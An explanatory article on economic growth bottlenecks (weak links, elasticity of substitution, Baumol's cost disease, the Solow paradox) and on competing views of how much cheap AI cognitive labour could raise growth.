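# Bottlenecks on economic growth, and whether cheap machine intelligence relieves them

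## What it means for growth to be held back by a bottleneck

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually report it as the yearly percentage change in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services produced, or in income per person. A bottleneck is an input or step so scarce that adding more of the other inputs raises output little until someone relieves it. For example, a bakery with one oven sells hardly any more bread after it hires a fifth baker. Whole economies may have bottlenecks too, and economists and technologists disagree about what they are. The question has become more urgent because artificial intelligence (AI) is making cognitive labour cheap. Cognitive labour is work that a person or an AI system can do by thinking and handling information. Growth could speed up enormously if the bottleneck is a lack of good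 thinking, but if it is something else, most of the extra thinking will add little to output until that bottleneck is relieved.

### Steady growth through electricity and computers

US income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate of about 2 per cent a year since 1870, enough to make people nearly twenty times richer over 150 years. Income fell below this trend in the Great Depression and recovered during the Second World War, but the trend itself stayed the same. Such steadiness is odd given how much technology changed. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was only beginning to experiment with electric light; fifty years later electricity had remade factories and cities. Engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet followed. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts growth at roughly 2 per cent a year throughout these changes.

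Computing is a stark example. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. In the Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article asks what someone in 1970 would have forecast if told how cheap computing would become. That person probably wouldn't have predicted another half-century of 2 per cent growth, which is what happened.

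Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, offered one reading of the steady 2 per cent growth line, which is that new ideas keep getting harder to find. On this reading, an economy with only the steam engine would have run into diminishing returns long ago, and each great invention arrived in time to keep growth from falling. AI might then be what sustains 2 per cent growth for the next fifty years. It is also possible that each invention made some tasks vastly cheaper while the rest of the economy continued at its old pace and limited overall growth. These explanations could both be true. The growth line alone cannot settle the question, because there is no United States without electricity to compare it with.

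### Growth accounting

The usual first step in finding out where growth came from is growth accounting, which the American economist Robert Solow put into its standard form in the 1950s. It splits the growth of output into a part due to more capital (machines, buildings, software), a part due to more labour, and a remainder:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of TFP

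Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of capital and labour combined, with each input weighted by its cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. For the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report average shares of 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour, and TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year. If capital grows by 4 per cent in a year and labour by 1 per cent, capital contributes 1.4 percentage points to output growth and labour contributes 0.65. If output grows by 3.25 per cent that year, the remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth.

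Economists calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by subtracting the contribution of added inputs from output growth, so it includes everything that more inputs cannot explain. A new kind of chip raises TFP, but so does a better-run factory or the repeal of a rule that kept good land idle. Errors in measuring capital also affect it. Because TFP combines the effects of ideas, institutions and regulation, it is hard to identify the bottleneck from growth accounts alone.

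A second limitation is that cost shares are good weights only for small changes. In a competitive market, firms pay for each unit of an input roughly what one more unit would add to output, so with a capital share of 0.35, 1 per cent more capital yields about 0.35 per cent more output. But if an input becomes a thousand times more plentiful, its share will change too, and whether it rises or falls depends on how well the input can substitute for the others.

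### Substitution and weak links

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another, σ is the percentage by which firms raise the quantity they use of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they do not change the mix at all, because the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, each input is essential. Firms buy more of the input that got cheaper, but not enough to offset the fall in its price, so its share of their spending shrinks.

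The same number applies to tasks. Divide everything an economy does into two groups of tasks, and call the amounts of each A and B. The standard formula for total output Y is then

Y^(−r) = a·A^(−r) + b·B^(−r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

and a and b are fixed weights. When σ is below 1, r is positive, which means that a very large A makes its own term very small. Take σ = 0.5, so that r = 1, and set both weights to 1. If A and B are both 2, output is 1. Multiply A by ten and output rises to 1.82. Make A infinite and output is 2, the amount of B, and it will go no higher. Most of the possible gain came from the first tenfold improvement. Meanwhile the share of spending that goes to the first group falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent after that tenfold rise, and towards nothing after that. B has become a weak link, a task that limits the whole output because the other tasks cannot make up for it.

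The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea its best-known form in 1993, partly with the space shuttle Challenger in mind. Challenger launched in record cold in 1986, and the O-rings, rubber seals between parts of its rockets, turned brittle and leaked, destroying the shuttle. In Kremer's O-ring model, output depends on the chances of success at every task multiplied together. If each of ten tasks goes right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a sound product is about 90 per cent. If one task's chance of success falls to 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 46 per cent, and perfecting the other nine tasks would raise it only to 50. Challenger was a failure of quality, while growth economists mostly worry about quantity, but the arithmetic is similar. Jones gives two examples closer to ordinary production, the broken supply chains of the Covid-19 pandemic and the chip-making machines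 of the Dutch company ASML.

Decent evidence suggests that σ has been below 1 in the past. Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3 across tasks, based on studies of how readily firms replace workters with capital. Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds, because firms that replace workers with capital can also hand whole tasks over to machines, which makes the elasticity between capital and labour higher than the one across tasks. The share of income that goes to computers has also fallen since 2000, as one would expect with σ below 1. But this evidence comes from periods when machines gradually became cheaper and better, and no one has estimated σ in an economy where a third of all inputs became free.

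### A ceiling on the gains

Weak links put a number on how much an economy could gain from perfecting some of its tasks. Let the first group of tasks have a cost share s, and suppose that machines become infinitely productive at them. In the formula above, the A term made up a fraction s of the total. It now vanishes, leaving the B term, which was the fraction 1 − s. Undoing the power −r gives the result that Jones and Tonetti derive:

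new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Everything turns on s and σ. Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and infinitely good, free software would make the economy about 2 per cent larger. That is a startlingly small return on infinity. Cognitive labour is a bigger prize. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for tasks that AI could do, which makes s one third. With σ = 0.3 the gain is 19 per cent. (Their draft prints 18, but 1.5 to the power 3/7 is 1.19.)

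| σ | Free software (s = 2%): output as a multiple of today's | Free cognitive labour (s = 1/3): output as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The right-hand column shows why the dispute over σ matters. At σ = 0.3, free cognitive labour raises output by about as much as nine years of ordinary growth at 2 per cent a year. At 0.75 output more than triples, and at 0.9 the economy is unrecognisable. Once σ reaches 1, no task is essential and making even one task free sends output to infinity, which is a good reason to think that σ for the economy as a whole is not 1. At σ = 0.3, even if tasks accounting for 95 per cent of all costs became free, output would rise to only 3.6 times its original level.

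These figures are not forecasts, although people quote them that way. Each is a one-time increase in the level of output, so a gain of 19 per cent spread over twenty years adds a little under 0.9 points to yearly growth during those years and nothing afterwards. More importantly, the formula holds the other tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti assume "no other changes", which means that office workers whom AI replaces do not retrain as electricians or nurses, nobody invests the extra income in new machines, and AI researchers discover nothing that would help a builder build faster.

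With the A term gone, output is proportional to B, so doubling the remaining tasks doubles the economy. Output therefore has a ceiling for any given B, and the dispute is over whether very cheap machine intelligence can raise B, how quickly, and what would stop it.

### Four accounts of the bottleneck

For Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, the limit lies in people and institutions, institutions being the laws, property rights, organisations and habits that decide who may do what and who gains from it. Growth depends on "the quality of your best people or institutions", Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, and sheer numbers predict little: Renaissance Florence had perhaps 60,000 people. Nor does intelligence do much by itself. Very successful people have eight or nine strengths together, plus determination, and it is the bundle that is scarce. Cowen's best example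 is clean water. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce at all. Cowen grants that AI systems will be both clever and conscientious, and still expects them to add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. (Over 35 years that happens to come to 19 per cent, the same as the ceiling at σ = 0.3, though Cowen did not get there by that route.)

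Patel asked why ten billion extra people, all brilliant and hard-working, would barely affect growth if, as admirers of institutional reform believe, fixing a research agency could noticeably speed it up. Cowen answered that most factors have diminishing returns and that the extra minds would be held back by law, government and energy supply. This is a weak-link argument with a longer list of links. *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, adds data and "human stupidity" to the list. A long list probably describes the world better than any single factor would, but it also lets a defender of the argument explain almost any disappointing result after the fact.

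In Jones's account, production has to combine thinking with scarce inputs, so growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Getting better at what we already do well changes little. This generalises William Baumol's cost disease, in which services with slow productivity growth become relatively more expensive as wages follow those in faster-improving sectors. Jones observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Physical scarcity matters too, since AI will not create more land, as Conversable Economist notes. Jones still thinks growth can accelerate sharply if AI and robots eventually take over nearly every task, because few weak links would remain. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, disagrees about the timing. It expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year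 by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. Such a rate would count as explosive growth, far above anything a rich economy has sustained.

*Heretical thoughts on AI*, a 2023 essay by Eli Dourado, blames rules and politics for holding back growth. It considers what AI would do for each large sector of the economy. Land-use policy drives the cost of city housing, and new power lines and geothermal plants face years of permits and lawsuits. Obstacles in transport included a ban, then fifty years old, on supersonic flight over the United States, and in medicine clinical trials had become extremely expensive. Media has few such barriers, so Dourado expects AI to transform it, but media is only about 2 per cent of world GDP. He argues that stagnation will continue, however good the models get, unless people do the slow political work of reform in the big sectors.

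Unlike a shortage of land or copper, a rule is something a legislature can in principle remove very quickly. So Dourado is pessimistic about AI but quite optimistic about reform. Dourado also assumes that AI will not change the politics. That seems the least secure step in the argument, because a cheap cure held up by a slow approval process would give voters a strong reason to want faster approvals. Dourado does allow for being wrong, and recalls first seeing online video in 1998, at about one frame a second, and confidently concluding that it would never work. But Dourado adds that a prediction that online video would never contribute much to economic growth would have been correct.

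Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that such limits exist but doubts that they last. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes this argument about "powerful AI", which both it and *The Adolescence of Technology* define as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Just as economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or land, Amodei proposes to speak of the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people achieve when only the quantity or quality of thinking rises. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Amodei makes the comparison with an air force, which gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes.

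Amodei names five limiting factors, which a web simulator based on the essay, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, sets out:

- Experiments take time. A study of five-year survival lasts five years, whoever designs it.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected yet.
- Some systems are so complex that more thought barely improves a prediction about them.
- People may refuse to change, and the law may require a human decision.
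- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can shift.

At first these factors hold intelligence back severely. Later, Amodei writes, "intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors", though they never disappear entirely. For instance, a better instrument might get more information from each experiment. In the formula, cheap machine intelligence raises B after a delay. Similarly, machines in Jones and Tonetti's model take over more tasks as they improve, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than if the division of tasks were fixed. Jones and Amodei therefore disagree more about how quickly this happens than about the mechanism.

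Amodei's critics disagree about whether he makes too much or too little of bottlenecks. One commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* finds the essay too timid, arguing that with many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, no one can be confident that a given bottleneck has no way round it. The point has some force, though it assumes that solutions exist. Cowen, writing in Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of the essay but thinks human imperfections and existing institutions and laws are more binding than Amodei does. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen imagines AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs, and argues that progress would still be limited by the rate of approval until the US drug regulator changes.

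The accounts overlap, and people who hold one would accept part of the others. But the accounts lead to different expectations about what would happen if cognitive labour became nearly free.

| Account | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People and institutions: Cowen | Growth rises by about half a point a year; well-run organisations gain most | Badly run firms or countries speed up greatly with the same leaders and rules |
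| Scarce complementary inputs: Jones | A limited gain at first; spending shifts to the tasks that remain scarce; growth takes off only after machines do nearly everything | Many years of growth far above 2 per cent while people still do a large share of essential tasks |
| Regulation: Dourado | Rapid change in media, little in housing, energy, transport or health until the rules change | Large productivity gains in those four sectors under the old rules, or reforms that bring none |
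| Intelligence works round the limits: Amodei | A slow start, then faster growth as AI loosens one limit after another | Years of abundant expert-level AI with no shortening of experiments, construction or approvals |

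## Live music, schools and hospitals: the cost disease

Live music is the textbook example of work that technology has hardly sped up. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of the performing arts in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966). Musicians' pay puzzled them. According to ArtsJournal's *Economist William Baumol*, four musicians needed as long to play a string quartet in 1965 as in 1865, yet musicians earned far more in 1965. Audiences or donors had to cover the increase.

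*Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) uses Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 as an example. The piece, first played in 1826, takes four people 40 minutes, or about 2.7 hours of labour. An American production worker earned $1.14 an hour in 1826 and $26.44 in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. At those wages, the players' time cost about $3 in 1826 and $70 in 2010. The performance became about 23 times as expensive even though it took the same amount of labour.

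### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into a model of a whole economy. Output per worker never changes in the slow sector, and in the fast sector it grows at a steady rate r. Write Y for output and L for the number of workers:

slow sector: Y_s = a·L_s

fast sector: Y_f = b·L_f·e^(rt)

Here a and b are constants, and e^(rt) is growth at rate r compounded over t years. The model ignores every cost except labour.

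Workers can change jobs, so an orchestra that still paid 1826 wages in 2010 would have no players. Baumol therefore assumes that both sectors pay the same wage, and that it rises in line with productivity in the fast sector, as W·e^(rt). Dividing the wage by output per worker gives the cost of one unit:

slow sector: W·e^(rt)/a

fast sector: W·e^(rt)/(b·e^(rt)) = W/b

In the fast sector, higher productivity exactly offsets the higher wage, so unit cost stays constant. Productivity in the slow sector doesn't rise, so its unit cost rises with the wage, without limit. The ratio of the slow sector's unit cost to the fast sector's is b·e^(rt)/a, which doesn't depend on the wage. The relative price therefore rises at the same rate however quickly wages grow, as long as both sectors pay the same wage.

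The effect on overall growth depends on how buyers divide their spending. If they always spend the same share on each good (σ = 1), they buy fewer and fewer concerts relative to cars. Baumol expected some services to shrink into a luxury trade or pass to amateurs, and thought that the large, fully staffed private house had already virtually disappeared.

Now suppose that buyers insist on concerts and cars in fixed proportions (σ = 0). Each car needs less labour every year, so to keep the two outputs in step, workers must leave the car factories for the concert halls. If there are K slow-sector workers for every fast-sector worker at the start, the fast sector employs a fraction 1/(1 + K·e^(rt)) of all workers after t years. Productivity is growing only for them, so the growth rate of the whole economy is

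r/(1 + K·e^(rt))

which sinks towards zero. If productivity in the slow sector does grow a little, overall growth sinks towards that slower rate instead.

For example, suppose two sectors each account for half of all costs, and productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in one and 1 per cent in the other. Overall growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by cost share, so it starts at 5.5 per cent. After 20 years, a fast-sector worker makes 6.7 times as much as before and a slow-sector worker 1.22 times as much. Making one unit of each good used to take one worker per sector, and now takes 0.15 of a worker in the fast sector and 0.82 in the slow one. The slow sector's share of spending is therefore 0.82 out of 0.97, or about 85 per cent, and overall growth has fallen to about 2.4 per cent.

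| Years elapsed | Price of the slow good relative to the fast good | Slow sector's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 70% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 85% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 30 | 97% | 1.3% |

Nobody gets poorer in this example. Output of both goods doubles in the first 20 years. The fast sector improves by 10 per cent a year throughout, but it matters less and less because its products have become so cheap.

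For that reason, Helland and Tabarrok dislike the word "disease". Someone on the average wage had to work about 2.7 hours to pay for the quartet in both 1826 and 2010, but in 2010 the rest of their pay bought vastly more. Their objection is fair for society as a whole, but it is less comforting to people whose pay has lagged behind. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses possible ways to help poorer people who can no longer afford certain services as inequality grows.

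### Evidence from American industries

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) tested the model on US industry data for 1948 to 2001. Prices clearly rose faster in industries with stagnant technology than elsewhere, as the model predicts. The real output of these industries also fell relative to the rest, so buyers shifted somewhat toward other industries, and assuming that they buy in strictly fixed proportions is too pessimistic.

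Spending moved towards services anyway. Helland and Tabarrok put services at about 60 per cent of the US economy in 1950 and 80 per cent in 2018. This shift seems to have slowed growth, but by much less than in the example above. Helland and Tabarrok cite the economist Dietz Vollrath, who calculated that the move towards industries with slower productivity growth lowered overall productivity growth between 2000 and 2015 from 0.5 per cent a year to 0.4 per cent.

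The pattern shows up even within a single trade. Since 1950 the real price of a new car in the United States has halved, while the price of repairing one has risen by about 75 per cent. Helland and Tabarrok also compared 139 industries between 1987 and 2016 and found that prices rose most where total factor productivity grew least. The steepest increases were in industries with both very low productivity growth and a highly educated workforce.

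Part of that correlation may arise because statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by its prices. If they overlook an improvement in quality, they overstate the rise in price and understate the growth of productivity. This is an obvious concern in medicine. The Harvard health economist David Cutler told Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* that the argument holds for sectors without technological change, and that health care has a lot of it. But between 1950 and 2010, output per worker in manufacturing rose sixfold relative to output per worker in health, education and government services, and mismeasurement is unlikely to account for all of that.

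### Waste, regulation and subsidy

American public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, in 2015 dollars, yet the maths scores of 17-year-olds have barely changed since 1978. Health spending per person rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2016, to $10,363. Many people conclude from such figures that the money must be going to administrators and amenities such as climbing walls.

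Helland and Tabarrok found that neither administration nor buildings explain the rising cost of education. Administration took between 15.7 and 17 per cent of spending at public universities from 1980 to 2014, with no upward trend, and the share for running and maintaining buildings fell. Schools employ only about 0.4 principals and administrators per 100 pupils, too few to account for much of the increase. Lawsuits also explain little of the rise in medical costs. Malpractice payments come to about $4 billion a year out of $3.3 trillion in medical spending, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a sweeping reform would cut medical spending by 0.5 per cent, including the savings from fewer needless tests.

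Hospital paperwork is harder to rule out, because there is a lot of it, but it probably does not explain most of the rise in health spending since 1950. American doctors in office practice need 2.2 administrative workers each, twice as many as Canadian ones. But a cost that has always been high does not explain an increase, and to account for most of this one, paperwork would have to take up 82 per cent of all health spending today.

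Pay explains much more of the rise in spending. Schools spent 2.6 times as much on each teacher in 2013 as in 1950, mostly on salary and benefits, and they also hired more teachers per pupil. Between 1980 and 2007, spending per pupil doubled while staff per pupil rose by only a quarter. Most of the extra money therefore went on paying more for the same amount of staff time, and there is little reason to expect that to improve test scores.

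Helland and Tabarrok also note that Americans have bought more teaching and medical care as prices have risen, whereas they would have bought less if these services had simply become more expensive to produce. Cost disease can explain this, because the productivity growth that pushes up the price also makes buyers richer. With subways, by contrast, New York and Los Angeles pay 2 to 10 times as much for a line as cities in other developed countries do, and they put up with old infrastructure rather than build. Helland and Tabarrok blame the high costs on union contracts and on a legal system that lets too many people block a project.

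Helland and Tabarrok's own figures on doctors do not fit Baumol's simple model very well, though. In that model everyone's pay rises together, but in the United States doctors' real incomes have tripled since 1960, while average income has risen by only half and barbers and bus drivers have gained almost nothing. General wage growth accounts for a factor of 1.5, so something else must have doubled doctors' pay on top of that. Helland and Tabarrok argue that skill became scarcer because growth in educational attainment slowed while technology kept raising the demand for skill. That probably explains a good part of the extra increase. But lawyers' incomes only doubled, so doctors seem to have had some further advantage, and licensing is an obvious candidate.

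Helland and Tabarrok found little sign that prices rose faster in industries where rules multiplied. But their index of regulation counts only rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. States license doctors and certify teachers, so the index misses the rules likely to matter most in hospitals and schools.

Tabarrok's colleague Bryan Caplan made a different objection in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, arguing that a rule can cause a growing problem even if it never changes. He imagines a 1960 law that caps monthly rent at $500, far above the market price. The law has no effect for years, but as rents rise towards the cap, it begins to cause a shortage, which then gets worse. Similarly, a rule that gym teachers must have a degree becomes more expensive as graduates' pay rises. Caplan also blames government spending on schools and medicine, which raises demand, and doubts that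 cost disease explains even half of the price increases in the two sectors.

One reader replied that letting nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) take over more of doctors' work would save money only once, because nurse practitioners' pay would then rise too. By this argument, reform would lower costs at first, but much of their growth would continue.

Arnold Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, also attributes much of the high prices to governments that subsidise demand and restrict supply. Kling admits that health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries, which counts against this explanation because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistakes. But patients in most of those countries pay little out of their own pockets, so the countries' policies may be more alike than they look.

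Cost disease is probably the main reason these prices have kept rising for so many decades in so many countries. Rules and subsidies have more to do with how high prices are and whether anyone may offer a cheaper substitute. The rules could therefore become much more costly once AI systems are good enough to be that substitute.

### Workers that can be copied

Cowen used to be sceptical about cost disease. In *Do Artists Suffer from a Cost-Disease?*, Cowen and Grier (1996) argued that artists can raise their productivity through new ideas, and that the arts need not be labour-intensive at all. By 2025, Cowen put cost disease first among his reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. His emphasis had moved from what technology can do to what organisations will do with it. He suggests that AI enthusiasts who doubt this sit in on a university faculty senate meeting.

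In the 2024 interview with Patel, Cowen guessed that government consumption is perhaps 18 per cent of the US economy, health care almost 20 and education 6 or 7. Adding the non-profit sector brings Cowen's total to half of the economy. Cowen thinks none of it is likely to use AI well soon, and that more efficient rivals might take 30 years to replace it. But the categories overlap, since a public school belongs to both government and education and many hospitals are non-profits, so the slow adopters may make up rather less than half.

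Even if slow sectors made up a full half of the economy, they would not by themselves explain Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. If AI added 10 points to productivity growth in the fast half, the whole economy would at first grow 5 points faster, though the gain would shrink as spending shifted to the slow half. For the initial gain to be only half a point, AI would have to add just one point to productivity growth in the fast half. The forecast must therefore depend largely on the other bottlenecks Cowen lists, such as energy and regulation.

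Patel objected that the mechanism depends on a limited supply of workers. Barbers' wages rise because barbershops must compete for workers with more productive employers. AI workers can be copied, so every barbershop and restaurant could have 1,000 times as many workers without luring any away from Google. In Baumol's equations, the cost of a service with slow productivity growth is the human wage divided by output per worker, but this holds only while a human has to do the work. Once an AI copy can do it, the relevant cost is that of running the copy, and the sector's productivity grows quickly.

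Cowen answered that cost disease, usually illustrated with barbers and string quartets, is "more general than that". Suppose production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes plentiful. The other four then limit output more, and extra intelligence is worth less and less.

Patel seems right about the wage mechanism, and Cowen is right that scarcity can move somewhere else. But we can predict little from the general argument without knowing which input is now scarce. In a barbershop it would be hands at first, because a copied program cannot hold scissors. If robots could cut hair, the limit would be demand, since people do not want a thousand times as many haircuts. Haircuts would become very cheap, and customers would spend the money they saved on something else. Whether hospitals and schools would go the same way depends on what they would still be short of.

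### Diagnosis and teaching

Medicine may soon no longer be short of diagnostic skill. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) described a study published in *Science* that compared its MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

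Suppose, for illustration, that diagnosis accounts for a tenth of medical spending. If it became free and nothing else changed, spending would fall once by a tenth, but the rising wages of nurses and surgeons would keep pushing up the remaining costs.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because medical judgement also decides how hospitals spend the other nine tenths. Helland and Tabarrok note that the rate of spinal surgery varies sixfold across the United States. Differences between patients explain only 10 per cent of the variation, and there is no evidence that more surgery brings better results. At the Virginia Mason hospital system in Seattle, physicians standardised back pain treatment around methods with scientific support and cut the cost per case by 55 per cent. This suggests that good decisions can save several times what they cost to make. But Virginia Mason did this without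 AI, and if other hospitals have been slow to copy it, a lack of advice may not be the obstacle.

Licensing and liability rules also limit how much of a doctor's time AI can save. American states generally reserve the practice of medicine for licensed people, so a program can suggest a diagnosis, but a doctor usually has to approve it and prescribe the treatment. If the suggestion is wrong, the patient may sue the doctor. A careful doctor will therefore check the program's work, even if the program is right more often than the doctor. Malpractice payments are a tiny share of health spending, but fear of lawsuits could still keep a person involved in every step.

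Some of these steps take very little thought. In a 2019 comment on Econlib, David Manheim complained that doctors had to order routine tests individually and that rules prohibited automatic refills of certain drugs. A better model does not remove such requirements. This part of medicine fits Dourado's account of growth well, since the capability is arriving but the saving depends on legislatures and courts.

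The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, went further in September 2026 and announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

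This looks like the slow adoption that Cowen predicted, but it also reflects how pupils learn. They learn by doing the work themselves, so a pupil who has a program write an essay doesn't learn from it. The scarce input is the pupil's own time and effort. AI could still raise what pupils learn in an hour, as a good tutor does, and a blanket ban prevents that as well as cheating.

Teaching with fewer teachers was possible well before modern AI. Helland and Tabarrok describe the Math Emporium at Virginia Tech, which by 2012 taught introductory maths to 8,000 students a year in a former discount store. Students worked through computer lessons at their own pace, at any hour, and put a red plastic cup on the monitor when they wanted help from a person. Four instructors led seven courses of 200 to 2,000 students each, and more students passed than before. Online courses can teach even more students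 at once. If 25,000 people enrol in one and only 5 per cent finish, 1,250 students have completed it, compared with 40 or 50 in an ordinary university class.

In 1967 Baumol observed that teaching machines and closed-circuit television had not shifted the limits on class size. In 2019 most university teaching still consisted of someone talking at the front of a room. This may be because universities are bad at changing, or because students need a teacher who notices whether they turn up. We cannot tell which from these records, but cheap AI would lower the cost of teaching much more if the first explanation is the main one.

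### Services that people want from a person

People may also want some services from a human being even when a machine could provide them equally well. Baumol originally drew a similar distinction between products like air conditioners, whose buyers neither know nor care how much labour went into them, and services like teaching or live performance, where the labour is "an end in itself". Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call such services "relational goods" and give them as one reason why spending may not follow automation.

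If people strongly prefer human work, they will keep paying for it however capable AI becomes and whatever laws legislators repeal. The history of music suggests that this preference is strong for some purposes. Helland and Tabarrok put the price of a live concert ticket at about $100 and a recording of the same piece at $10 or less, and people still buy tickets. Any good chess program on a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, but chess fans still follow his games.

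But price matters too. People now listen to music mostly on recordings. Helland and Tabarrok point out that "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" once meant people. Households replaced them with machines as wages rose, and few people miss having a person wash the dishes. People may say they would always want a human doctor or teacher while the alternative is poor, but it is hard to know what they will choose when the machine is better and almost free.

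Growth need not slow even if people always want some services from humans. If people always spent a fifth of their income on these services, and productivity grew by 1 per cent a year there and by 10 per cent everywhere else, the economy would grow by about 8 per cent a year indefinitely. Growth slows only if that share rises, say to a third and then a half. This could happen because people refuse to cut back as human services become relatively expensive, or because they want proportionately more of them as they get richer.

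Economists have argued about how income affects health spending. Robert Hall and Charles Jones reasoned that as people get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them and an extra gadget less valuable. They predicted that Americans would want to spend 30 per cent or more of their income on health by 2050. Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo later found that when changes in the oil price made oil-producing regions of the United States richer, health spending there rose proportionally less than income. This counts against Hall and Jones, although a regional oil boom is small compared with decades of growth.

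Helland and Tabarrok see nothing wrong with a future in which people spend most of their income on live music. They also expect cost disease to fade once most workers are musicians, because wages cannot then rise faster than productivity in musical performance.

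## Computers since 1950: when calculation became almost free

During the Second World War, the US Army employed rooms full of people, called "computers", to work out artillery tables on desk calculators. Machines then took over arithmetic and made it extremely cheap. Since arithmetic is a kind of cognitive labour, computing is probably the closest historical precedent for cheap machine intelligence.

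Calculation became perhaps ten times as efficient in the century before the Second World War. Nordhaus found in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) that computer power grew by an average of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001, which compounds to a factor of about 400 billion. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* puts the total improvement over calculation by hand at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used.

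Prices show the same trend. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* gives the cost of hardware that can do a billion arithmetic operations a second. In 2018 dollars, it fell from $46.4 million in 1984 to $956 in 2000 and three cents by late 2017. Other measures show a slower fall. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that computing became about ten times cheaper every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. At that rate it would become 10,000 times cheaper in 16 years, while the HumanProgress figures imply nearly 50,000 times cheaper from 1984 to 2000. The difference hardly matters for the question of growth, since calculation became almost free either way.

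### The Solow paradox

Robert Solow, the economist behind growth accounting, wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business had grown by almost 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but had since grown at about half that rate while offices filled up with computers.

The Bennett Institute (2023), a policy research centre at Cambridge, describes three kinds of explanation for this paradox. Some economists think the gains are real but late. Robert Gordon and Nicholas Bloom argue that innovation itself has become less productive, so computers may have been offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. Others suspect that the statistics understate how much the economy produces, because official price indices miss some of the improvement in computers.

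The statistical explanation is partly right, since Nordhaus's prices fall much faster than the official ones, but it can't explain much of the slowdown. Suppose computers make up 2 per cent of what an economy produces, and statisticians understate their yearly improvement by 10 percentage points. Measured growth would then be 0.2 points too low, but productivity growth had slowed by well over one point.

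### Electric motors and the factory

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David made the best-known case that computers would take time to raise productivity, by comparing the computer with the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected it to every machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use.

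The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shaft that drove the machines. This saved some fuel but little else. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and the old one often had decades of use left.

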